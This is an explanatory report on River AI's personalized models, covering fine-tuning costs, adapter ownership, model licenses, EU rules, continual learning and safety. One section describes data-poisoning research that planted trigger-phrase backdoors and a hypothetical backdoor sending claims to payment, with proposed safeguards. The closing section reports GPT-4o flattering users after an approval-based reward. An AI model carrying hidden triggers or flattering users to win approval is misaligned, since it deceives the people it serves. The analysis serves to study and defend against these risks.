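A company can also use an open model and a rented one together. In its legal test, Fireworks had the open model GLM 5.1 do most of the work and let it call Opus 4.7 for advice. GLM chose when to call Opus, often while checking a draft, and did so 0.83 times per task on average. It then usually followed the advice and worked for longer. Together, the two models passed 18 of 100 tasks for $368. GLM alone passed 12 for $121, and Opus alone passed 14 for $954.

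With only 100 tasks, the lead over Opus could be luck, but a system that roughly matches Opus at 39 percent of the cost is still attractive. The advice added $246 to the bill and six passes to the score, or $41 per additional pass, which is very little compared with the cost of a lawyer's time. Fireworks didn't fine-tune GLM for this test, so a company could try the arrangement before training anything.

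The insurer could do this more simply by having its custom model sort every claim and send the uncertain ones to Opus. Suppose the custom model is right on 930 of 1,000 claims, and 35 of its 70 mistakes are among the 100 claims it is least sure of. It is then right on 65 of those 100. If Opus gets 85 of them right, the total rises to 950, but if Opus also gets only 65 right, the insurer has paid for Opus without improving the total. The insurer can check this on its set-aside claims.

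Sending some claims on to Opus would raise the insurer's cost well above 1 percent of using Opus for everything. The custom model costs 0.036 cents per claim and Opus costs 3.8 cents, so sending on 10 percent of claims would bring the average to 0.416 cents, or 11 percent of the Opus-only cost. Sending on just 1 percent of claims would bring it to 1.9 percent.

### How many requests pay for the training

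Training and staff time are fixed costs, which the insurer pays before the custom model sorts its first claim. The number of requests needed to recover them is

requests to break even = fixed cost / saving per request.

Suppose the insurer spends $1,000 on computing, enough for about three training runs, and $50,000 on 500 hours of staff time to clean the archive, write the scoring program and test the results. If the custom model saves one cent per claim, the insurer must process 5.1 million claims to recover the $51,000. At 2,000 claims a day, that would take about seven years. With the same costs and savings, a company that handles 100,000 requests a day would need 51 days.

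At the prices given earlier, the answer depends heavily on the model that the insurer would otherwise rent:

| Rented model | Cost per claim | Saving per claim | Claims to recover $51,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.8 cents | 3.76 cents | 1.4 million |
| Opus 5.5, 90% discount on the rules | 1.64 cents | 1.60 cents | 3.2 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.9 cents | 1.86 cents | 2.7 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.095 cents | 0.059 cents | 86 million |

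If the alternative is Luna, the insurer would need 118 years to recover the cost of training its own model. If Luna sorts the claims well enough, the insurer has no financial reason to train one.

Once a custom model is much cheaper than the rented one, making it cheaper still hardly affects whether a project pays off. With Castform's 3-cent search, a company recovers $51,000 after 1.73 million searches if the small model is 54 times cheaper, and after 1.72 million if it is 100 times cheaper. For River's customers, the volume of requests and the fixed cost therefore matter much more than whether they pay 2 percent of Opus's price or less than 1 percent.

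The simple formula assumes the saving per claim stays the same. Suppose the rented model costs 1.1 cents per claim and the custom one 0.1 cents. After 2 million claims, the insurer has recovered $20,000. If the rented price then halves, the saving drops to 0.45 cents, and recovering the remaining $31,000 takes another 6.9 million claims, for a total of 8.9 million. Retraining adds to the fixed cost. At one cent saved per claim, recovering the cost of each $10,000 update takes another million claims.

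Accuracy can outweigh all of this. If staff time costs $100 an hour and a claim sent to the wrong desk takes three minutes to fix, each mistake costs $5. If the custom model is right 93 percent of the time and the rented one 91 percent, the custom model saves an average of 10 cents per claim in corrections. With the one-cent saving on computing, the insurer would recover its $51,000 after about 464,000 claims, or less than eight months at 2,000 a day. But if the custom model is 0.2 percentage points less accurate, the extra corrections cost one cent per claim and cancel the computing saving.

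## What a company owns when it owns its model

River AI promises in its press release that people and organizations will own the AI they use. Another company made the insurer's base model, the insurer trained the adapter, and River supplies the computers. The insurer controls some of these parts much more firmly than others, and it can judge how much by considering what it would have left if River closed or doubled its prices.

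### Taking the adapter elsewhere

An adapter is useless without the base model it was trained on, so the insurer would need both. Alibaba publishes the Qwen weights, so anyone can download the 35-gigabyte base model. The adapter is on River's machines, and the insurer would need River to hand over a copy.

In its marketplace listing, River AI offers to store checkpoints for a monthly charge per gigabyte but doesn't mention downloads. The short example River publishes with its Python package has no download command either, but it covers only a few functions, so this is weak evidence. Marketplace buyers must also accept a license agreement. The insurer should check that agreement, or ask River in writing, before it trains anything. River invites buyers to request a private offer, so a large customer may be able to negotiate the right to a copy.

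River's central promise is ownership, but if only River can run the adapter, the insurer is closer to renting its model. The insurer has chosen what the model learns, while River still sets the price and can withdraw the service.

River's rival Thinking Machines does allow downloads. Its *Downloading Weights* gives a single command that saves the adapter's weights and a configuration file. According to its *Manage Checkpoints*, customers can also keep a checkpoint indefinitely or set it to expire, for example after seven days. An insurer that set the wrong checkpoint to expire could lose its only copy, which is another reason to download a copy.

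With the adapter and the Qwen weights, the insurer could run its model in a free inference program such as vLLM. It should use the 8-bit version of Qwen it trained on and repeat its test on the set-aside claims, because a different program will produce slightly different probabilities.

The insurer would also need a machine to run the model. The Qwen model fits on one large data center GPU, which costs $11 an hour at Together AI's full price for a B200. Renting one all month would cost $7,920, but the insurer could sort its 2,000 daily claims in a single batch and rent the GPU for one hour a day, which would cost $330 a month. At the hosted price used earlier for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same claims would cost about $22 a month. Leaving would make the computing about 15 times as expensive, though an insurer could easily afford it. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes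 at 8 bits per weight, so the insurer would probably have to rent a machine with eight of these GPUs, for $88 an hour.

A supplier can also force a customer to move by dropping a base model. Doubleword, which runs open-weight models for customers, retired Kimi K2.6 on 30 October 2026. Doubleword's *Kimi K2.6* recommends GLM 5.3 as the replacement. A customer that only sends prompts can switch by changing the model name in its code and testing the results. If River replaced Kimi K2.6 with GLM 5.3, a customer with a Kimi adapter would have to train a new one. The customer could instead look for another company that still runs Kimi K2.6 and accepts adapters trained elsewhere, but only if it had its own copy of the adapter.

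Installing River's software on the insurer's own computers would solve several of these problems. The adapter, the base model and the claims would be on machines the insurer controls, and River could not retire the base model. River has not disclosed how much of its business works this way. The insurer would still depend on River for the training software, so its contract should guarantee that the finished model comes in a format other programs can read and that the insurer can keep running it after the software license ends.

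### Who may use the claims

Babuschkin's worry about laboratories training on their customers' data applies more to consumers than to businesses. The largest American developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default, but under their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. An insurer with such a contract may therefore gain no protection by moving to River's hosted service, where its claims data would still be on another company's computers.

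River's marketplace listing shows a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an outside auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The report is useful evidence about River's protection against intruders and mistakes, but it doesn't limit what River itself may do with customers' training data, and the listing doesn't cover who may use that data.

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* gives an example of such a limit. Customers grant the company a limited license to use and copy their datasets "as needed to provide the Services and comply with applicable law". Under that wording, Thinking Machines would have difficulty justifying training its own general model on an insurer's claims. The insurer should ask River for a similar limit that also covers the answers the model writes during training. The model writes 51,200 answers in the run described earlier,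 and many would repeat details from the claims. The adapter can memorize such details too, so the insurer should guard it as carefully as the archive.

The archive and the scoring program would also cost far more to replace than the adapter. In the earlier estimate, $50,000 of the insurer's $51,000 went on staff time to clean the archive, write the scoring program and test the results. If River lost the adapter, the insurer could train another on Tinker for about $324, but replacing the cleaned archive and the program would mean repeating most of the staff work. The insurer's independence from River therefore depends mainly on keeping its own copies of both, which it can do whatever River's terms are.

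### What the base model's license allows

The insurer never owns the base model. It has a license from the developer, and the licenses for the models reported on River's service differ:

| Base model | License | Main condition for a business |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the license and notices when passing on copies, and mark changed files |
| GLM-5 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice when passing on copies |
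| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | The same, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K2" |

All three allow commercial use and fine-tuning without a fee. Apache 2.0 is the most reassuring for a business because its copyright license is explicitly irrevocable and it also licenses the contributors' relevant patents. Even if Alibaba released the next Qwen model on worse terms, or not at all, the insurer could keep using this one.

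The extra condition for Kimi K2 applies to any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It also covers modified versions, so fine-tuning doesn't remove it. An insurer that earns $300 million a year from car insurance passes the second limit, at $25 million a month. It is less clear whether a program that sorts claims in the back office counts as part of the car insurance and, if it does, where the insurer would display the name. The insurer could ask Moonshot, or avoid the question by choosing Qwen. It should also read the license for the exact version it plans to use, since a developer can change the terms with each release.

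The insurer's legal claim to its own adapter is less certain. Copyright protects human expression, and a training program sets an adapter's weights by calculation. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. That case concerned an image, and the insurer could argue that its staff shaped the adapter by choosing the examples and the scoring rules, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

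Trade secret law is a better fit. It protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An adapter can qualify, but the Qwen weights cannot because they are published. But the insurer has no claim against a rival that trains a similar adapter on its own archive. If someone posts the insurer's adapter online, the insurer can sue that person, but the secret may be permanently lost. Since River stores the adapter, the insurer needs confidentiality clauses in its contracts with both River and its own staff.

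### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) may have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that customizes such a model could worry that these duties then apply to it too.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tre

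 a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company's duties then generally cover only the modification.

A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to change the weights takes about four more. LoRA needs somewhat fewer because the base weights stay fixed. With Qwen's 3 billion active weights and 102.4 million tokens of answers, the insurer's run takes about 1.8 × 10^18 operations. Generating the answers would add about a third.

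Alibaba reported 36 trillion training tokens for its earlier Qwen3 family. If Qwen3.6 was trained on the same number, its training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations, and the limit is a third of that, or about 2.2 × 10^23. The insurer's run would be about 117,000 times smaller than the limit. Because both runs involve the same number of active weights, the insurer would have to train on 12 trillion tokens to reach the limit, which would cost about $14 million at Tinker's price for this model.

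If a company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission uses fixed limits instead. For most general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations, and the insurer's computation is still about 18,000 times below it. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations.

River's customers are therefore very unlikely to become providers by fine-tuning. But some developers release models under licenses that exclude the EU. If a company builds one of these models into a product and sells the product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, however little training it did.

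The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses that apply regardless of the amount of computation. They cover AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Sorting car insurance claims is not a listed high-risk use, but an insurer that reused its custom model to price health policies would face much heavier duties.

### American resilience with Chinese base models

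Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst's chief executive, said in River AI's press release that his firm views River's agenda as "a priority for American resilience". Yet the models reported on River's service come from the Chinese Qwen, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek families. Every company that builds on one of these models through River's API adds to the number of American businesses that rely on Chinese base models.

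This reliance is easy to exaggerate. The weights are a file of numbers, so when River runs them on its own machines, the insurer's claims don't go to the Chinese developer, and the developer can't switch off a copy River has already downloaded. But the Chinese laboratories could stop releasing models, and Babuschkin told General Catalyst that he also worried about someone embedding behaviors in the weights.

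If the releases stopped, River would suffer sooner than most of its customers. The insurer could keep sorting claims with its present model for years, but River has to attract new customers, and its catalog would look worse each time a closed laboratory released a better model. Babuschkin also argued that whoever releases the models controls part of the ecosystem, because companies come to rely on the weights. Companies also come to rely on the software and skills that develop around a model. Engineers write inference programs for the models that people use, and a developer that sets the standards for those programs has influence even though it gives the model away.

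Support for American open-weight models follows commercial interests closely. Nvidia, which can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, signed the open letter mentioned in The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of their money from closed models, did not. Taneja supports American open-weight models and also wants the United States to keep its lead in closed ones.

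### Behaviors hidden in the weights

A backdoor is a planted behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much training text an attacker must control to create one. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added a few poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

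With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when given the trigger. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

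The experiment is good evidence that planting a simple behavior is easy. It is weaker evidence about the models on River, which are larger, and about harmful behaviors more complicated than gibberish. It also doesn't show that any Chinese developer has planted anything. The researchers studied an outsider who can only put documents where a developer might collect them. A developer planting a behavior in its own model would have far more control over the training. Using an American base model removes the worry about a Chinese developer, but outsiders could still try to plant behaviors in it, because American developers collect text from the web too.

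For the insurer, the danger would be a phrase that makes the model send any claim containing it straight to payment. The insurer's accuracy test would almost certainly miss this backdoor, because the model scores the same with or without it if none of the 2,000 set-aside claims contains the phrase. Training the adapter may not disable the backdoor either, because it leaves the base weights unchanged and the training claims never trigger the behavior.

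Random checks are a weak defense. If staff review 1 percent of claims and a gang uses the phrase in ten of them, the chance that staff review any of the ten is less than 10 percent. The insurer would do better to limit what the model can do by itself. For example, a separate program could hold every payment above $2,000 for a person to approve, whatever the model decides. This would also protect the insurer from the model's ordinary mistakes, which are much more likely than a backdoor.

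### American alternatives and River's own models

River could reduce its dependence on China now by offering American base models. One candidate is Thinking Machines' Inkling, which the investor Tunguz lists among the open models released in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights, within River's advertised range of 35 billion to 1 trillion, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too large at 2.8 trillion. Inkling's Apache 2.0 license would let River run it without special permission, but River would then rely on a direct competitor for future versions.

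Amazon's Ergo, another American option, is further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is. That gap could matter for an agent that does long, difficult tasks, but probably not for sorting claims. The insurer might even manage with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. It has about 117 billion weights, far fewer than Inkling. Before training, the insurer can compare such models with Qwen on its set-aside claims. If the difference is small, it loses little by choosing an American model. River AI says in its marketplace listing that it adds models regularly but doesn't name any, so the insurer would have to ask which of these models it can train there.

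In the longer term, River plans to train its own base models and give away the weights. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that River was "excited to start" on this but was concentrating on customization for now. General Catalyst's resilience argument therefore depends mostly on models that, as of August, River had not begun to train.

River could afford the final training run. Training a model with 32 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations by the formula above. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the run takes 2 million chip-hours and costs about $6 million. A run ten times larger would cost $60 million, or about 5 percent of River's funding round. The experiments, data, staff and reinforcement learning needed to make a model competitive usually cost much more than the final run, and River would have to pay for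 them again with each new generation.

River would also have to choose a license. A developer can publish a model's weights and still forbid other companies from selling access to them. Such a restriction would protect River's income and leave its customers more dependent on it. Under Apache 2.0, customers could keep running the model if River shut down, and Fireworks could start selling training for it the day it came out.

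## How a model could keep learning from one user

The insurer trains its model in planned runs, tests the result and then leaves the weights unchanged, perhaps for months. River's next planned layer, personalization, would update a model much more often, for one person at a time. In one example Babuschkin gave General Catalyst, a user says "be more casual, like we're friends", and that request starts training that changes the weights.

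Existing assistants handle such requests without any training. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. In the simplest version, a program saves a line such as "prefers a casual tone" and adds it to the prompt of every later conversation, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

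For a simple preference, few methods work better than notes. The user can read, correct or delete them, and they work with any new model on the day it comes out. They are also cheap. If a user sends 50 messages a day and the program adds 2,000 tokens of notes to each, the model processes an extra 100,000 tokens a day. That costs 1.2 cents at the $0.12 per million input tokens that River charged for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

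But a note holds only what someone managed to put into words, and a long list of notes can contradict itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning by updating its weights could let a model form new abstractions. No frontier model could do this when the essay appeared.

### Turning reactions into rewards

One of the two routes Babuschkin named is online reinforcement learning, which he compared to a recommendation system that trains continuously on what its users do. Suppose a user asks for an email and the model writes a formal draft. The user then sends it, rewrites it, complains or gives up. A program turns that reaction into a reward, such as 1 if the user sends the draft unchanged and 0 if the user rewrites it. A training update then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring drafts more likely, and the updated model writes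 the next draft.

The insurer's program could have the model sort the same claim eight times and compare the results, but a person reads one draft and reacts once, if at all. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on real chatbot conversations. Other researchers had filtered these conversations for feedback such as complaints and requests for revision, and only about 3 percent of the original set passed.

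The reactions that do arrive are noisy, because a user may rewrite a draft for reasons unrelated to its tone. Suppose this user sends 60 percent of casual drafts unchanged and 50 percent of formal ones. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes nearly 400 reactions to each style. Collecting them would take about five months at five usable reactions a day, or about seven years if the user has ten conversations a day and only 3 percent of them contain a usable reaction. A recommendation system avoids this problem by pooling the reactions of millions of people, but a model trained that way learns what people like on average, which River wants to avoid.

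A supplier could get more from each reaction by having another AI model read the complaint, then score eight new drafts against it. The personal model could also ask its user well-chosen questions. *Guardian Angels*, a proposal from mid-2026 for highly personalized models, includes this technique, known as active learning. Both ideas rely on the user's words more than on the bare reward. (Rewarding a model for its user's approval can also teach it to flatter.)

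### Using the instruction as a teacher

Babuschkin's other route, on-policy self-distillation, lets a model learn much more from a single sentence, such as "be more casual". Distillation trains one model, the learner, to imitate another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, but only the teacher has that sentence in its prompt. The learner answers a message. A program then runs the answer through the teacher to calculate how likely the teacher would have been to choose each token, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's. If this works, the learner writes as though the instruction were in its prompt.

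For each position in the answer, training reduces

difference = sum over all possible next tokens of p × ln(p / q).

Here p is the learner's probability for a token, given the user's message and the answer so far, and q is the teacher's probability for the same token, given the same text plus the instruction. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The program adds it up over each answer and averages the totals over many answers.

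Suppose only three words could open the email:

| First word | Learner | Teacher | Learner after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hello | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hey | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The difference starts at 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.90 and falls to 0.59 after the update, though a real update would usually be smaller. Self-distillation makes "Dear" less likely and "Hey" more likely, and doesn't change the probability of "Hello". A reward of 0 for the whole email would have counted against every word in it, including the correct date of the meeting.

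"On-policy" means that the learner practices on its own answers. If it only copied the teacher's emails, many of which begin with "Hey", it would get little practice at continuing casually after it had already written "Dear". Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* and generally got better results with on-policy practice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the method to ordinary conversation. Their teacher is given the user's next message and an instruction to use it as a guide. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training suppresses them. If the next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem, the probabilities hardly change, so the weights hardly change either. The program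 therefore doesn't have to identify feedback first, and it needs only the one answer the user has already read.

The method doesn't determine how widely an instruction should apply. A user who wants casual emails to friends may still want formal letters to a landlord. A note can state that exception, but in self-distillation the model has to learn it from the practice messages. If those are all emails to friends, the model may also write casually to the landlord.

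### What the model learned from simulated users

The closest published test of Babuschkin's example used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write the user's reactions and judge the results. The larger model picked the trained model's summaries over the original model's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 percent after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the trained model soon changed its style to match.

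The trained model did as well as, or slightly better than, the untrained model with a full description of the user in its prompt. For preferences that fit in a sentence, training therefore worked about as well as a good written description, though the model had only the user's reactions to learn from. But the simulated user reacted to every answer, and the same model served as both user and judge. A real person who commented five times a day would need ten days to supply 50 reactions, and those reactions would be less consistent.

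Training an instruction into the weights can also work better than leaving it in the prompt. Ye and colleagues tested this on 500 medical questions, using instructions that help a model answer them. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, got 59.4 percent right without the instructions, 66.4 percent with them in the prompt and 76.3 percent after self-distillation. A larger Llama model gained less, going from 72.2 percent with the prompt to 76.7 percent after training. Some of the improvement may come from practice on medical questions.

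*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting an instruction back in the prompt after a model had learned it lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. A user who has trained a model to be casual and then types "keep it casual" out of habit could get a worse answer than one who leaves the instruction out.

Corrections that contain the right answer carry a different risk. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length before answering, and let the teacher see full solutions to mathematics problems. All five then scored lower on competition problems, with relative drops of up to 17 percent. A teacher that can see the solution is less likely to use words like "wait" or "maybe", so training suppressed them, and the learner checked its work less often. Showing the teacher only the final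 answer did less damage. In one model, switching off the reasoning during training avoided almost all of the loss, even though the model reasoned again during the test. Personal models would learn from corrections that reveal an answer, such as "no, the total should be 412", as well as from requests that don't, such as asking for a casual tone.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that learns something new can lose abilities it had before. For example, training a model to use a casual tone for one user could make it worse at arithmetic. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and avoiding it is the hard part of continual learning.

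In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when trained on labelled examples and when trained with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B each way on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that had become equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their old ability.

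The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained model had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task. That distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71 percent in the language models. Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original because it strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, while training on marked examples can push it toward answers it would almost never have written. The researchers confirmed this in the image experiment. From all the perfectly correct sets of labels, they chose the one closest to the original model's behavior, and ordinary training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

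River could use this distance as a warning sign, because measuring it doesn't require testing the model's old abilities. It is less useful when a user asks for a change in style. The insurer's training only has to change how the model sorts claims, but a request to "be more casual" is meant to change nearly every answer, so it should produce some distance.

Self-distillation did well in an early test with several updates in a row. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching Qwen2.5-7B three skills one after another: using tools, answering science questions and medical reasoning. Each time, the teacher saw a worked example. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it got worse at each skill once training on the next began. The model was also taught about natural disasters from 2025,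 after its original training data ended. It answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A model without this extra training got 91 percent when it always had the right article in its prompt, so for facts, too, a note was at least as good.

Self-distillation did badly in a harder test. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Self-distillation raised the model's mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 percent and the tool-use score was 9.9 percent, down from 48.9 percent before any training. The model trained with GRPO improved more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

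The two teams used different versions of self-distillation and different tasks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues tested the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues had adapted to conversations a few months earlier, which makes their result more worrying for River. But Kleine Buening and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and the earlier preferences stayed strong. Those preferences were compatible, though, and learning to be casual and then to give examples is probably easier for a model than learning mathematics and then coding.

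Part of the difficulty is choosing a teacher for the second update. Suppose the model has learned to be casual and the user now asks for metric units. If the teacher is the original model with "use metric units" in its prompt, it writes formally, and training pulls the learner back towards formality. If the teacher is the current model, it writes casually but also has any bad habits the learner has picked up. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a teacher that moved 5 percent of the way towards the learner at every step led to a complete collapse after the third task. Updating the teacher only occasionally worked much better in a test on mathematics alone. A supplier could also keep the original model as the teacher and put all the user's instructions so far in its prompt, but it would then still need the notes.

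Another defense is to mix old material into the training. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the model can write this material itself, so the supplier doesn't need the original training data. Most of the paper's experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task, and the method worked only if the model had enough spare capacity.

A personal model that learns for years could run out of capacity. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes four successive updates under a restriction that keeps the published model file unchanged, bit for bit. After the fourth, the model retained 31 percent of what it had recalled from the first task. Each update also had less room than the one before, and at that rate 90 percent of the total would be used up within twelve updates. An ordinary adapter doesn't have that restriction and may last longer, but a user who triggers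 one update a day would reach twelve in less than two weeks. None of these experiments included anywhere near a year of daily updates.

### Storage, cost and mistakes

Storing a personal model is cheap if each user has only an adapter. At the 200 megabytes assumed earlier, a million users would need 200 terabytes. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, each user's adapter would cost 0.4 cents a month, or 12 cents if 30 daily checkpoints were kept. A rank-1 adapter would need a sixteenth of the space of a rank-16 one. In *Write small, learn forever*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025) explored rank-1 adapters for the AI infrastructure company Baseten as a way to update a model almost continuously, but said they were no longer sure LoRA was the right approach.

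The updates are cheap too. If a user gets 20 answers a day of 500 tokens each, a daily update trains on 10,000 tokens. At Tinker's training price for the 35-billion-weight Qwen model, about $1.18 per million tokens, that costs 1.2 cents, plus a small charge for running the teacher. Rereading 2,000 tokens of notes all day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs the same. Extra practice costs more. Ye and colleagues used 6,400 answers to train one set of instructions into a model. At 300 tokens per answer, writing and training on that many would cost about $5.

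To check whether an update has damaged the model, the supplier could have it answer 200 test questions at 500 tokens each. That would cost about 13 cents, eleven times as much as the update, or $49 a year for each user. A supplier would be tempted to test less often, and the user, unlike the insurer, has no set-aside claims to test the model on and detect any damage.

Undoing a bad update is easy only if it was the latest one. If the user asked for a casual tone on Monday, metric units on Tuesday and shorter code comments on Wednesday, restoring Sunday's adapter removes all three. To remove only the casual tone, the supplier would then have to repeat the other two updates, so it would have to keep the user's messages. Asking the model to be formal again might work, as it did for the simulated user, but that adds another update. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests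 keeping what a model learns in a removable adapter, but is unsure how well this would work. If the preferences were stored as notes instead, the user could delete the line about tone and keep the rest.

A new base model creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the old adapter won't work with it. The supplier could use the old personal model to teach the new one, but the new model might then copy the old one's weaknesses along with the user's preferences. Saved instructions and conversations are a better starting point, since the new model can act as its own teacher. If a supplier moved its users to a better base model twice a year, each adapter would last about six months, while the instructions and conversations would remain useful. To own a personal AI that lasts, the user would therefore need a copy of those records as well as the weights.

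### Hardware close to the user

River wants such a model to run near its owner. In a research job notice posted on 27 July 2026, the company asks for people who can make models adapt in real time to "local user interaction without catastrophic forgetting", so it considers forgetting an open problem. The people it hires would also develop ways to train small parts of a model, as LoRA does, for River's own personal hardware.

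The chip appears to be at an early stage. River AI's *Member of Technical Staff, Hardware, RTL Design Engineer* is a job listing for someone to define the architecture of an AI accelerator and the components around it, which has to be done before a factory can make the chip. River AI's *Member of Technical Staff, Hardware, Performance Engineer* (2026) lists duties that include building simulators to predict how the chip will handle real models, and emulators that let programmers write software before the chip exists.

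Both hardware notices describe "personal hardware for local inference", which means running a model on the device. In the research notice, River also expects the model to learn from local use. River has not said whether this training would happen on the device or in a data center. This matters for privacy, because training in a data center would mean sending the user's conversations, or something derived from them, off the device. River also has not disclosed the type of device, its price, release date, memory size or power consumption, or how large a model it would run.

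Memory is probably the tightest limit, because the 35-gigabyte Qwen model wouldn't fit in the memory of many laptops. It needs only about 3 gigabytes of its weights for each token, so a device that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory could write at most about 33 tokens a second, which is fast enough for conversation. Training on 10,000 tokens for the daily update would take about 1.8 × 10^14 operations by the formula given earlier, or 18 seconds on a device that sustains 10 trillion operations a second. The device could answer the 200 test questions overnight, in about 50 minutes if it took them one at a time.

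A smaller model would fit more easily but might learn less well, because self-distillation depends on the model's ability to use what is in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that a 3-billion-weight model learned science questions less well through self-distillation than through ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation was ahead by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion. The 4-billion-weight model that learned to write casually shows that a small model can learn a simple style. For anything harder, River would need a device with room for a larger model or would have to train the model elsewhere.

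## Whether an AI shaped by its owner is safe

River also presents personal AI as a way to make AI safe. In the June launch post, Babuschkin argued that an AI is aligned by definition if it knows you and understands your goals, and you can trust it to act in your interest. If so, building an AI around the person it serves would make safety part of its design.

The conclusion follows, but only because most of what people mean by an aligned AI is one that you can trust to act in your interest. An AI can know you and understand your goals without being trustworthy. A dishonest financial adviser who knows a client's savings, family and plans in detail can cheat that client more easily. River's AI could gain this kind of knowledge by learning from its owner, but River would still have to make it trustworthy, and the definition doesn't help with that.

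A more modest version of the argument is sound. An AI can fail people by misunderstanding them, and a lab that tunes one model for billions of users has to guess what each one wants. A model that learns from its owner should guess wrong less often. But owners sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, and training can change behavior that nobody meant to change. Even an AI that serves its owner perfectly can harm other people.

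### What users approve of

Babuschkin said in August that AI "should feel like it is working for the person using it", in a statement quoted by The Next Web. An AI can also create that feeling by flattering the user. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

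A made-up example shows how a small change in rewards can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 50 percent of users. A flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the rewards are

- honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w
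- flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The two are equal when w is 0.4. Training favors honesty below that value and flattery above it. In a personal model that learned only from its owner's reactions, w would be 1.

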